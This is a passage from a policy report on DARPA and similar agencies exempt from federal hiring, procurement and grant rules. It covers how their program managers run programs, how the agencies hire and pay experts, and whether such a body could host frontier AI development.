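# ARPA-style agencies and other government structures built to bypass bureaucracy, and whether they could run frontier AI development

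## The ordinary rules and the agencies exempted from them

Since 1958 the United States government has set up several small agencies and exempted them from some of its usual rules for hiring people, buying technology and funding research. The oldest and best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Defense Department research funder whose early work included the forerunner of the internet. The government later created similar agencies for intelligence, energy and health, and Britain and Germany have built their own versions. Most of these are ARPA-style agencies, small public funders whose temporary program managers choose, steer and stop research done by outside teams. A few do other work, such as investing in companies or writing software for other departments.

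An exemption's value depends on the rule it lifts. The ordinary rules slow agencies down, but mostly for reasons that made sense when Congress wrote them and still do.

### Hiring an expert

Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, federal jobs went largely to political allies and personal connections. The act replaced patronage with open competition, and the "competitive service" it created now includes most federal civilian employees, about 1.2 million people in September 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes what an agency has to do to fill one of these jobs.

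Staff first analyze the job by listing its tasks and the skills each one requires, or confirm that an earlier analysis is still accurate. They post an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's job site, with eighteen required items, from the pay grade to the rules for veterans. After the deadline, the personnel office removes ineligible applicants, which in most cases means those who are not US citizens. It checks the rest against government-wide minimum qualifications set by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and ranks those who pass. The manager with the vacancy sees a list of candidates only after this ranking, then holds interviews and makes an offer. A manager who knows from the start which cryptographer the office needs must still follow this process, and that cryptographer may not rank near the top.

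The hiring process took 101 days on average in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026), and the target is 80. That average predates the second Trump administration's changes, some of which should help hiring while others hinder it. Many agencies used to rank applicants by questionnaires on which they rated their own skills, often from one to five. OPM's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 ended the use of self-ratings for ranking and required at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire, which should help agencies distinguish specialists from applicants who merely rate themselves highly. But the Congressional Research Service also records that an executive order of October 2025 told every agency to form a committee that approves each vacancy before anyone fills it. Announcements for all but the lowest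 grades must now include four essay questions, one of them on how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders. From January to October 2025, a freeze also stopped most civilian hiring, with exceptions for national security and a few other fields.

The ordinary rules also limit pay. Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades and a supplement for expensive cities. The law caps that pay, including the supplement, at the rate for a certain rank of political appointee, which is $197,200 in 2026. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), the OPM director's memorandum to agency heads, lists a higher limit of $228,000 for senior executives and a separate class of senior scientific posts, provided the agency has a certified system for appraising their performance. Bonuses can add to this, but total pay for the year is capped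 at $253,100 for most employees and $292,300 for senior staff under a certified system. An agency cannot exceed these sums to outbid a company for an exceptional engineer, however large its budget.

### Buying technology

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for purchases. In a large competitive purchase, an agency decides what it needs and publishes a solicitation with the terms and the standards for judging offers. It then evaluates the proposals, often negotiates with the bidders, and signs a contract.

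*Defense Contracts* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), measures the time from solicitation to signed contract at the Department of Defense (which has used the name Department of War in its own documents since September 2025). For awards of $50 million or more, the median rose from 185 days in fiscal year 2019 to 255 days in fiscal year 2022. For awards between $250,000 and $50 million, it fell from 36 days to 29 over the same period. The common complaint that government contracting is slow and getting slower is therefore true only of large purchases. The 29-day median is low partly because it includes orders placed under existing contracts, and neither median counts the planning that comes before a solicitation. A purchase on the scale of a large computing cluster would fall in the $50 million-or-more group.

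A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. GAO (2025) told Congress that it received 1,688 cases in fiscal year 2025 and met the deadline in every protest. It ruled on the merits in 380 cases and upheld the protest in 53 of them, or 14 percent. But protesters won some form of relief in 52 percent of cases, since agencies often back down before a ruling.

In one dispute from that year, the Air Force wanted portable satellite terminals and told bidders that the equipment had to have a particular certification when they submitted their offers. ATP Gov offered certified terminals for about $300 million. Its rival iGov won with an offer of about $180 million for a terminal that would need modification and then a new certification. ATP objected that it would have proposed a different and more capable model if it had known that certification could wait. GAO agreed that the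 Air Force had announced one standard and applied another. But GAO can only recommend a remedy, and the Air Force kept iGov, citing cost, delay and national security. If ATP had filed within five days of its debriefing, work on the contract would have stopped automatically while GAO considered the case. The procedure gives bidders some assurance that an agency will apply the standard it announced, but the agency risks a stop of up to a hundred days on a contract it has already awarded.

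The FAR is now changing. In June, the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three releases of proposed rules that would rewrite it. Agencies had already begun using simplified text under temporary deviations. The second release covers sixteen parts, including those on negotiated contracts and on research and development, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The work was still under way on October 1, and Kevin Rhodes, who has led it, had agreed to stay on in a limited role to help finish it, according to Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026). If the final rules are as short and permissive as their sponsors promise, an exemption from the FAR will be worth less than it was when most of the bodies below obtained theirs. The GAO timings predate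 the rewrite, so they cannot show whether this has started to happen.

### Paying for research

Most public money for university science goes out as grants. Under a grant, the government funds a project the researcher proposed and does not expect a product in return. The agency chooses among proposals by peer review, in which other scientists in the field read and score them. Officials then fund the proposals in order of score until the money runs out.

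The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, adds a second stage in which an advisory council looks over the panel's scores. On its long-standing calendar, an application sent in February goes to reviewers in June or July and to the council in August or October. The project can start between September and December, seven to ten months after the application, if the proposal succeeds at the first attempt. Peer review keeps officials from handing money to friends, and it brings in knowledge that no agency has on its own staff. Apart from the wait, critics usually complain that a proposal has to please several people at once, which puts an idea at a disadvantage if one reviewer finds it brilliant and another finds it absurd.

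An ARPA-style agency lets one person, the program manager, design a research program and decide who will do the work and who should stop. Program managers are experts who usually serve three to five years.

### The exempted bodies

Each body in the table is exempt from some of these rules or their foreign equivalents, most often those on hiring, procurement or both. In-Q-Tel avoids nearly all of them because it is a private nonprofit.

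| Body | Founded | Reason for founding | Budget and staff | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 1958, Department of Defense | The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 | $4.322 billion (fiscal 2026); about 100 program managers | Funds research for national security |
| In-Q-Tel | 1999, on the CIA's initiative | The CIA was falling behind commercial information technology | Money from the CIA and other agencies | Invests in young companies whose products intelligence agencies could use |
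| IARPA (Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity) | 2006–2007, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies wanted a DARPA for problems they shared | Part of the intelligence budget | Funds research for intelligence work |
| ARPA-E (Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy) | 2007 in law, first money in 2009, Department of Energy | Fear that the country was losing its technical lead, in energy above all | $350 million (fiscal 2026) | Funds early energy technology |
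| US Digital Service | 2014, Executive Office of the President | The failed launch of the HealthCare.gov insurance site in 2013 | Part of the White House budget | Builds and repairs government software with its own staff |
| Defense Innovation Unit | 2015, Department of Defense | The military had trouble buying from technology start-ups | Part of the defense budget | Buys and tests commercial technology for the military |
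| ARPA-H (Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health) | 2022, Department of Health and Human Services | A gap between basic medical research and usable treatments | $945 million (requested for fiscal 2027) | Funds health research |
| ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency) | 2022 in law, at work since 2023, Britain's science ministry | A wish for a research funder outside the ordinary grant system | Part of the British science budget | Funds high-risk research |
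| SPRIND (Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation) | 2019, Germany's research and economics ministries | German research led to too few new products and firms | Part of the German federal budget | Runs competitions and finances inventors and companies |

Exemption from the ordinary rules evidently does not protect an agency from the ordinary budget process, and the American agencies' budgets are diverging. For fiscal year 2027 the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for DARPA, about 17 percent more than the year before. ARPA-E's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $200.3 million, down from $350 million in 2026 and $460 million in 2025. The latest cut falls entirely on research projects, since the $40 million for running the agency stays level. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) argues for the agency's $945 million on the ground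 that no other part of government has the structure and legal powers to do its work.

The name has also spread beyond the agencies in the table. The 2021 infrastructure law authorized an ARPA for transport, ARPA-I, which announced its first two projects, on bridges and on mapping, only in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Listening Matters for Moonshot Programs* groups it with DARPA, IARPA, ARPA-E and ARPA-H, and credits them all with a tolerance of risk, powerful program managers and research that has to meet milestones. The federation helped set up ARPA-I, so it is not a neutral judge of the model, but these traits are a fair account of what the founders of each new agency hope to copy.

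DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It pays companies, universities and outside laboratories, which it calls performers, to do the research. In 2020, industry received 62 percent of its money, universities 18 percent, and federal laboratories and research centers 15 percent. The rest went to other nonprofits and foreign organizations. Yerger (2024), an economist who takes a skeptical look at the agency in *A Case Study on DARPA*, grants that this arrangement has advantages. DARPA avoids the cost of buildings and equipment and the bureaucracy that would manage them, and a single program manager is responsible for each project. The core staff can stay at around 150, few enough for everyone to know everyone else.

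Yerger counters that the agency has to find competent performers and then monitor them, which also takes effort and may push it toward large, established firms. He also doubts that such independence lasts. In 1972, with the Vietnam War unpopular and military spending under scrutiny, Congress confined the agency to research with a direct military use, added oversight, and put "Defense" in its name, changing ARPA to DARPA. He argues that a small, obscure agency attracts less of this attention, which makes the model hard to enlarge. The argument is theoretical and one episode does not prove it, but it deserves serious consideration from anyone who would give such an agency a very large and visible job.

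The bodies in the table fall into three kinds. DARPA, IARPA, ARPA-E, ARPA-H and ARIA fund research. In-Q-Tel, the Defense Innovation Unit and, for much of its work, SPRIND buy from companies or invest in them. Only the US Digital Service, which President Trump turned into the US DOGE Service in January 2025, built things with its own staff.

These differences are clearest in what the government has after the money is spent. A research funder has results, and perhaps some rights to use them, while the scientists and laboratories stay with the organization that did the work. A buyer has a product, and an investor has a stake in a firm. A government team that builds its own system has a working system and, as long as it can retain them, the people who understand it.

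This matters for AI because the most advanced AI work needs people, machines and a finished product in one place. Frontier AI development means training general-purpose models at or near the best current capability, including the research and computing this requires. An organization *hosts* this development if it employs or directs the researchers, controls the computers and holds the trained model. It *funds* the development if it pays for work that another organization carries out and controls, whether by grant, contract, prize or investment. By these definitions, DARPA funds its research but hosts none of it, even when its program managers steer it closely.

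Could a small body with exemptions like these host frontier AI development? Or could it only fund such work in somebody else's laboratory?

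## How a term-limited program manager starts, runs and ends a program

DARPA's program managers have to leave within a few years. A typical program lasts four to six years, so a manager who wants to take one from first idea to final test has little time to spare.

### From an idea to an approved program

DARPA hires people largely for their ideas. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, applicants send a résumé and a preliminary proposal for a new program, and successful applicants get a two-year appointment that can be extended to four. Serving managers often find their own successors. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a physicist who managed programs from 2017 to 2023, recalls that a manager he had met once phoned to recruit him a month before he was due to take leave from the University of Chicago to run a start-up. Ranka (2019), in *DARPA—Enabling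 Technical Innovation*, recalls starting work three weeks after his interview with the director, which is faster than ordinary federal hiring rules would allow.

Elliott estimates that nine in ten program managers end up running a modified version of the program they pitched to get the job, or something else entirely. New managers spend their first months talking to researchers and possible military users, holding workshops, and paying for small trial projects called seedlings. Ranka says a seedling should move an idea "from disbelief to doubt." *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) describes one that paid a Stanford mathematician to analyze data with topology, the mathematics of shape. He found patterns that existing methods had missed, and the director then approved a full multi-year program.

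Before that approval, a manager needs good answers to a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, devised for judging proposals. In paraphrase they are:

- What is the program trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do this today, and where does current practice fall short?
- What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
- Who would care, and what would change if it succeeded?
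- What could go wrong?
- What will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it worked?

Fisher, a computer scientist who managed programs at DARPA from 2011 to 2014, adds a ninth question to the list in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), asking why DARPA should be the one to do the work. She describes a thirty-minute pitch to the heads of the technical offices and the agency's leaders, followed by thirty minutes of questions. Only the director of the manager's own office and the director of the agency have to approve the program. Ranka says the process can take anywhere from a few weeks to years. He says the list can expose a program that nobody has thought through, but he knows of no way to tell in advance whether a new program will succeed.

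The idea for a program can come from its manager, the defense secretary's office, DARPA's director or a company, so the popular picture of a lone manager with a vision fits only some programs. Cheney and Van Atta found this range of sources when they examined nine programs. They chose cases they could get information about, so their sample cannot show how common each source is.

### Choosing the performers

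After approval, the manager writes a public call, or broad agency announcement, which sets out the goals, the measures of success and the rules for applying. Ranka says this takes about a month. Companies and universities then have 45 to 60 days to apply, and the manager often holds a workshop where they can ask questions and find partners. Evaluation takes two months and contracts another three, so applicants wait roughly five months between the deadline and the start of work. The wait at the National Institutes of Health is seven to ten months, a difference hardly large enough to explain DARPA's reputation. Ranka puts the whole process, from writing the call to finishing contracts, at about six months, although his figures add up to nearly eight unless some steps overlap.

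The larger difference is who chooses the proposals. In ordinary peer review, a panel of outside scientists decides by vote, whereas a DARPA program manager picks the panel, leads it and recommends what to fund, and superiors sign off. *Program Management at DARPA* (Jackel 2019) describes this process in Jackel's robotics programs. He typically received five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund, and had perhaps a hundred to read. He appointed a handful of government employees to review them with him and produced a ranked list, which the director funded from the top until the money ran out.

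Averaging reviewers' scores puts divisive ideas at a disadvantage, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose three reviewers mark proposals out of five. One proposal gets 4, 4 and 4, and another gets 5, 5 and 1. The first wins by 4 to 3.67, even though two of the three reviewers gave the second the top score. A proposal can average close to five only if no reviewer gives it a low score. Averaging may suit a funder that wants dependable results, but it suits DARPA badly, because DARPA expects most programs to fall short of their goals and relies on a few big successes.

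A program also has to work as a whole. A manager may want to fund three different approaches to the same target, but the three highest-scoring proposals may all use the same approach. Outside reviewers who each read only a few proposals cannot correct for that.

### A display program, 1989 to 1993

DARPA's High Definition Systems program mostly followed these steps. In the late 1980s American electronics firms were losing ground to Japan, and many people expected high-definition television to be the next big market. Craig Fields, DARPA's director, thought better screens mattered to the military and to the industry that supplied it. Zenith, the last American television maker, had approached DARPA with a research proposal. Fields and his colleagues talked to other companies, held a workshop, and in 1989 started a $30 million program with a public call that drew 87 proposals.

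Fields then hired Marko Slusarczuk to run it. Slusarczuk had a doctorate in materials science and a law degree but did not specialize in displays. He had read about the program in the *Washington Post* and asked for the job. Reviewers from the armed services recommended liquid crystal screens mainly for Air Force cockpits, electroluminescent screens for Army vehicles, and plasma screens for Navy ships. Cheney and Van Atta note that each service tended to favor a technology it was already involved in. The reviewers rejected several ideas that were more novel, including a Texas Instruments projector chip that forms an image with tiny moving mirrors.

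Slusarczuk reviewed all the proposals again, consulted another manager, and funded the mirrors alongside the three recommended technologies. He could not cover the full cost at first, so he persuaded the company to accept part of the risk and found it more money the next year. He also paid for work on the machines and materials that screen makers would need. Any university group that received more than $250,000 had to send its lead researcher to a company in the program to learn what problems manufacturers faced.

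Slusarczuk had to show progress but faced no fixed milestones, and he says he never needed approval for a decision. Politics constrained him more than management did. The White House opposed federal help for particular commercial industries, which was part of the reason Fields lost his post in 1990. Slusarczuk widened the program from television to displays in general, and it ran until 1993. He reports that 80 percent of cinemas used the Texas Instruments technology by 2016.

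Cheney and Van Atta got this story largely from Slusarczuk himself. They also describe a contrasting case. In 1978 an engineer named Abraham Karem offered DARPA a long-endurance drone, and the program manager did not pursue it. The director overruled him and paid for the work from the director's office funds. Karem's design eventually led to the Predator, which American forces used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan.

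### How often managers overrule reviewers

ARPA-E offers better evidence than anecdotes because it collects outside reviews of every full proposal and lets its program managers depart from them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the review scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of them. The paper also examines 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015 and had received a total of $393 million. If ARPA-E had funded the same number of proposals strictly in order of average score, 55 percent of these projects would not have been funded.

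A lottery would have produced a figure of about 69 percent, the share of proposals that ARPA-E turned down. So the managers gave the reviewers some weight, but on this measure their choices were closer to a lottery than to the reviewers' ranking. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

Of two proposals with the same average review score, managers were more likely to fund the one with the wider spread of scores. This result loses statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney drop proposals with fewer than three reviews, but a related result grows stronger: a high top score helped a proposal, and a low bottom score did it no detectable harm. Managers also favored proposals that a reviewer had called "creative," even over others with the same average score, although the word appeared in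 only 2 percent of reviews.

In the short term, projects that managers funded despite low reviewer scores mostly performed about as well as the other funded projects. This is limited support for managers' judgment, because Goldstein and Kearney had no data on what the high-scoring proposals that managers passed over would have produced. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The data are still evidence that overruling reviewers does not make results much worse in the short term. They cannot show whether it produces the rare, very large successes that are supposed to justify it, since those would take decades to appear.

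Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues treat program managers' discretion as central to the ARPA model, but they recommend the model only for research with a practical mission on early-stage technologies.

### Milestones, stopping and handing over

Most managers today have less freedom than Slusarczuk had, and so do the teams they fund. Rival teams often work on the same problem and must meet milestones to stay in the program. The targets can be very specific. A 2010 ARPA-E program set a maximum cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour for electric-car batteries, which then usually cost $800 to $1,200.

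DARPA narrowed the competitors for its stealth aircraft program in stages. In 1974 it sent inquiries to aircraft makers and paid for small studies. Lockheed was not on the original list and asked to take part without pay. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Lockheed won the contract to build the test aircraft in 1976, and it flew the next year.

Between milestones, managers supervise far more closely than a grant officer would. Elliott brought together up to 200 people every six months, held working calls five times a week and spent whole days at performers' sites. He and Jackel each reported to their superiors only about once a year.

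ARPA-E, at least, has rarely terminated projects, although DARPA and its imitators have a reputation for killing those that disappoint. By early 2014 it had terminated 18 of its 362 funded projects, or 5 percent, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*, though many of the others could still fail. Managers mostly adjusted projects instead. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that they changed timelines especially often and reacted more to bad results than to good ones. Projects whose time or budget was cut produced less in the short term than others that ended up the same size. Managers may have been cutting the right ones, although the disruption of a cut could explain some of the gap. The study's 165 projects grew on average, from a planned 2.2 years to 2.7 and from $2.1 million to $2.4 million.

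The last step is transition, the handover of a result to an organization that will use, buy or manufacture it. Ranka estimates that only 5 or 10 percent of DARPA programs meet their goals and reach this step. He considers a program a failure only if its manager misunderstood the problem, set poor goals or overlooked the risks. This definition protects ambitious managers, as he intends, but it also makes failure hard for outsiders to measure.

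A transition requires a committed backer as well as a working prototype. Heilmeier would not let the stealth program build its aircraft until the Air Force agreed to support it, and the Air Force agreed only after the Pentagon promised not to take the money from existing Air Force programs, above all the F-16 fighter. The first operational stealth fighter arrived in 1981. Karem's drone had no such backing. An improved version flew in 1986, two years after DARPA's first contract for it, and the program passed to the Navy in 1987. The Navy had other priorities, and Karem's company did not survive as an independent firm. The design came back in the 1990s, when senior defense officials wanted a drone of this kind for Bosnia.

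### How managers fail

Elliott's list of failures starts with misjudging the problem, asking the wrong question or choosing the wrong moment. In an example from his own work, he spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that extracted causes and effects from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of it with a fine-tuned model that did as well or better on the first attempt. He thinks the idea was sound when he pitched it but that he failed to foresee how fast the field would move. Programs designed around four-year goals face this risk in any fast-moving field, and AI is one of the fastest.

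Elliott also made mistakes in managing people. DARPA hired managers for their big ideas, drive and communication skills, and paid little attention to management experience, which many of its academic recruits lacked. Elliott took longer than he would have liked to learn how much work it takes to get a large group of teams to cooperate. He also took on too much. He says a manager with eight programs and fourteen handovers under way will let some things slip, even with good support staff. The deadline makes this worse, because a manager who has to leave soon is already thinking about the next program to sell. Handing over a technology requires someone patient enough to approach many offices in the defense bureaucracy, and the visionary who started the program may be bad at this.

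Jackel warns that new managers suddenly acquire many friends, and that nobody who depends on their funding contradicts them. His predecessor told him that people would treat him like a king and that he should not act like one.

### What term limits buy and what they cost

Former managers give similar reasons for term limits. Fisher says the expiration date on every manager's badge creates urgency and leaves nobody enough time to build an empire. She also says that after a few years a manager has probably run out of surprising ideas and should make way for someone who has some. Goldstein and Kearney add that ARPA-E managers have no long career to protect, and so no reason to build up a record of safe choices. These arguments are plausible, but they rest mostly on the word of people who held the job and liked it, including Fisher, who returned to her old office as deputy director in 2021.

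The claim that managers have no career interest in their programs holds only inside the agency. Many come from organizations that DARPA funds and later return to them. Benjamin Mann ran the topology program that followed the Stanford seedling. When he left DARPA in 2010, he became a vice president of Ayasdi, a company the Stanford mathematician had founded based on the research. Cheney and Van Atta cite this as an example of a close network and do not suggest that he did anything wrong. Still, a manager who expects to work in the same small field afterward has some reason to keep its leading figures happy.

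Term limits also make it harder for the agency to retain knowledge. Cheney and Van Atta call DARPA's institutional memory weak, although they think formal calls, the Heilmeier questions and firmer milestones have helped. Managers rely heavily on contractors for technical and administrative support. If these contractors stay on when a manager leaves, people the government does not employ hold much of the program's working knowledge. An agency that only funds research can tolerate this, but one that hosted AI development would have to keep that knowledge itself.

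Some programs outlive their managers. Fisher started an $80 million program to build software that hackers could not break into, and left halfway through its four and a half years, but it did well without her. In 2017 a team of professional hackers, starting with full control of one section of a helicopter's mission computer, tried to break out and disrupt it in flight, and failed. But successors usually come to DARPA with their own ideas, and may change or even undo a predecessor's program. Jackel's first assignment was to take over two programs that were about to end, and he spent six months learning the fields.

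DARPA has made exceptions to its term limits. Stuart Wolf, an expert on magnetic materials, stayed from 1993 to 2005 and started about a dozen related programs. The director renewed his appointment year by year. It seems the agency will sometimes choose continuity over bringing in someone new if a manager is good enough.

### IARPA's tournaments and its change of direction

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, copied DARPA's use of temporary managers and competing research teams but emphasizes independent testing more. It commonly pays a separate group to measure the research teams' results, so that those teams do not evaluate their own work.

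IARPA's best-known contest, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited volunteers and submitted daily probability forecasts on about 500 questions in world affairs, each with a clear answer by a set date. IARPA scored them on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. In the simplest form of this measure, a forecast of 70 percent for something that happens scores 0.09, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, and forecasts that are confident and wrong are penalized heavily.

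The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It trained its volunteers, grouped the most accurate into teams, and gave their forecasts more weight. Tetlock has said that it beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Few research programs can decide so clearly whether to stop or continue, because in most fields the right answer isn't known within months.

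IARPA is moving toward work that intelligence agencies can use sooner. In April IARPA (2026) released five programs, all focused on AI, under a framework called the Emerging Technology Accelerator. They aim to extract useful information from sources such as satellite and map data, circuit designs and public videos. Aaron Lukas, a senior intelligence official, said the results should apply directly to the agencies' missions, and IARPA's director, Russell Miller, wants it to be their "front door" for new technology from private companies. This makes IARPA's work more like that of In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed investor, and less like open-ended contests such as ACE.

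## Hiring outside the civil-service rules

DARPA could hire Joshua Elliott directly after a manager phoned to recruit him, while most federal offices would have had to advertise the post and rank the applicants first. Several laws allow such direct hiring. They differ in whom an agency may hire, for how long and at what pay, but the pay is far below what a leading AI company gives a senior researcher.

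### Appointing experts directly

| Route | Who is eligible | Length of service | Number of posts | Pay ceiling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 10 U.S.C. 4092 | Experts the director chooses | Four years, plus up to two | 140 | $438,450 |
| ARPA-E's 2007 law | Scientists, engineers and other professionals | Three years for program managers, renewable | Up to 120 | $228,000 in basic pay |
| ARPA-H's 2023 law | Scientists, engineers, medical and other professionals | Generally three years for program managers | 210, including support staff | $400,000 in basic pay |
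| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits | Two years, plus up to two | No general limit | None on a salary the home employer pays |
| Special government employee | Outside experts and advisers | 130 days in any 365 | No general limit | Usually the top General Schedule daily rate |

DARPA's hiring authority comes from 10 U.S.C. 4092, *Personnel management authority to attract experts*. The director can fill 140 posts without the usual announcement, ranking or preference for veterans, and sets the salaries. Appointments can last four years, and the director can add up to two more after deciding that the agency's efficiency requires it, though DARPA normally stops at four. Appointees still need a security clearance for classified work and must follow the ethics laws.

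The pay ceiling is 150 percent of the vice president's salary, officially $292,300 in 2026. Until December 2024, only five DARPA posts could pay more than the vice president's salary. Congress then opened the higher ceiling to all 140, so a DARPA program manager can now earn more than the president's $400,000 salary. Bonuses cannot raise the ceiling, because the law allows them only while total pay for the year stays within the vice president's salary.

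The same section of law covers other parts of the Defense Department, including 35 posts at the Defense Innovation Unit. After the December 2024 amendment, the ten bodies with continuing authority had 327 posts in total. Congress had also given five posts to the official in charge of the department's AI work, but that authority expired at the end of 2024. *Attracting highly qualified experts*, a separate law in the U.S. Code, lets the defense secretary appoint people from outside government without the usual civil-service procedures. It allows up to 2,500 of these appointees at once, but their pay ceiling is lower, close to the one for senior executives.

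Congress gave ARPA-E much the same freedom as DARPA to choose people, but an ARPA-E program manager can earn only about half of what DARPA could pay for a similar job. ARPA-H can pay up to the president's salary. It is limited to 210 hires outside the civil-service rules, though the director can exceed that number by notifying Congress.

### Borrowing experts, or hiring them by the day

An agency can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A university and an agency sign an agreement that sends a professor to work for the government for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The professor can stay on the university's payroll and keep tenure and benefits while the agency repays some or all of the cost. Federal pay ceilings do not apply to a salary the university pays. Agencies now rely on these assignments to fill important roles, and some in Congress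 have questioned whether the law allows this.

Companies cannot lend staff this way, which is a serious gap for AI. According to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the vast majority of American AI security experts work outside government, in companies, universities, federally funded research centers, nonprofits and independent research. The act covers many of them, but not the staff of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The institute recommends changing the act or creating a new authority to cover company staff.

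"Special government employee" is a category in ethics law for people who serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Agencies typically appoint them as experts or consultants, and they can keep their outside jobs. Since 130 days is about half of a working year, the arrangement suits someone who reviews a model's safety tests or advises on a purchase, but not the head of a laboratory, who has to be there when a training run goes wrong.

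### What ARPA-H did with its freedom

Few outside studies have examined how these agencies use their hiring powers. GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024) covers ARPA-H from its first hire in April 2022 to July 1, 2024. By then the agency had hired 118 people and classed 66 of them as scientific staff. Only 15 of those were program managers, and 13 were program analysts, who support the scientific work. Four held posts in computer science, data science or computer engineering.

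ARPA-H hired 46 of the 66 under a 2022 law that freed it from the civil-service rules on appointments and let it recruit and screen candidates itself. It hired the other 20 through seven other routes, most of them open to any agency, such as promotion, transfer and the "direct hire" procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. It had not yet used the 2023 law with the presidential pay ceiling. The agency publicly announced 52 of the 66 positions, so it relied less on private contacts than the law would have allowed.

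The special authority did not make hiring program managers quick. Candidates first answer technical questions in writing, and senior leaders read the applications. Those who qualify then spend two to three months in interviews, where they present and defend research program ideas before the agency's leaders and a panel that includes doctors and scientists. The director then decides. GAO did not measure the whole process, but the interviews alone last most of the 101 days that federal hiring takes on average. ARPA-H seems to have used its legal freedom to test candidates more thoroughly, which is defensible for a job with this much discretion. Officials told GAO that they were trying to shorten the process.

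ARPA-H still had to follow some ordinary hiring procedures. It is administratively part of the National Institutes of Health and used the NIH personnel office. For posts that needed specialized skills, it could not make an offer until that office had cleared the candidate and checked credentials such as transcripts. Nineteen of the scientific staff were on the General Schedule, and officials said they had no flexibility over those salaries.

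GAO's main criticism was that ARPA-H had no process for planning its workforce. When GAO asked for planning documents, officials pointed to the agency's strategic plan, which set recruitment goals but didn't explain how to reach them. They intended to develop a workforce plan after their parent department approved a reorganization, but GAO told them not to wait. Officials also said they struggled to recruit a diverse scientific staff from a small pool of specialists, but they had not analyzed their data to see whether their outreach was working.

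Pay was another difficulty. Officials said private employers offered higher salaries and benefits, yet only six of the 66 had received a recruitment incentive and only four had received an advanced rate of pay. Nobody had checked whether these payments helped. ARPA-H accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, including one to study its use of pay incentives.

A formal plan may matter less to an agency of 118 people than GAO's criticism implies. GAO also did not assess whether the people ARPA-H hired were good at their jobs. The missing data on incentives is more troubling, because without it ARPA-H could not tell whether the candidates it lost would have accepted better offers or did not want the job.

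### One researcher's pay

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that no recruiting scheme will reach its full potential while frontier AI work pays so much more than federal pay ceilings allow.

Suppose a senior researcher at OpenAI is considering four years at DARPA. Under the 2026 ceiling, DARPA could pay $438,450 a year, or about $1.75 million in total. Over the same period, ARPA-H could offer $1.6 million in basic pay, and an ordinary General Schedule job could pay up to $789,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, which would come to $6 million over four years at the same rate. The researcher would give up about $4.2 million by moving to DARPA, plus their OpenAI salary.

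The OpenAI figure is an average over all its employees, so a senior researcher probably receives more. Shares can also lose value, and employees of a private company cannot always sell them. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but only a very large fall in the share price would close it. Some reported offers are much larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how widely it made such offers.

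A salary at the same ceiling, $438,450, could well be a raise for a university scientist. DARPA has traditionally recruited many of its program managers from universities, so the 2024 increase may help its existing work a good deal. The increase does much less for an agency that needs people who have recently trained a frontier model, since most of them work for companies.

ARI wants Congress to create a pay system for AI and data science jobs in national security, exempt from the pay caps for ordinary and senior staff. Congress has loosened pay rules for particular occupations before, including cyber jobs at the Defense Department. But matching the OpenAI average would mean paying individual researchers several times the president's salary, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that for hundreds of people.

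### Shares and conflicts of interest

A researcher who arrives with $5 million in OpenAI shares faces a separate problem. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids federal employees to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" if it would have a direct and predictable effect on their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer and any organization with which the employee is negotiating for a job count as the employee's own. The ban also covers special government employees and borrowed professors, so a professor on loan from Stanford could not decide whether to fund a Stanford laboratory.

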